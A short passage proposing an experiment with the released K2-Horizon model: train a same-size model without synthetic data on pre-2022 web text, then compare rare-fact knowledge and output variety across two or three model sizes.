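K2-Horizon's public release makes a larger experiment possible. Its 0.9-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens, and the main corpus contains roughly 12 trillion that aren't synthetic. Someone could train a second model of that size without the synthetic data, using about an eightieth of the flagship's pretraining compute, and compare the two models' knowledge of rare facts and variety of output. They would also have to use only web pages from before 2022 to keep out AI text collected by accident. The result might not hold for much larger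 models, because the team's ranking of data mixes reversed between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The comparison would therefore need at least two or three model sizes.
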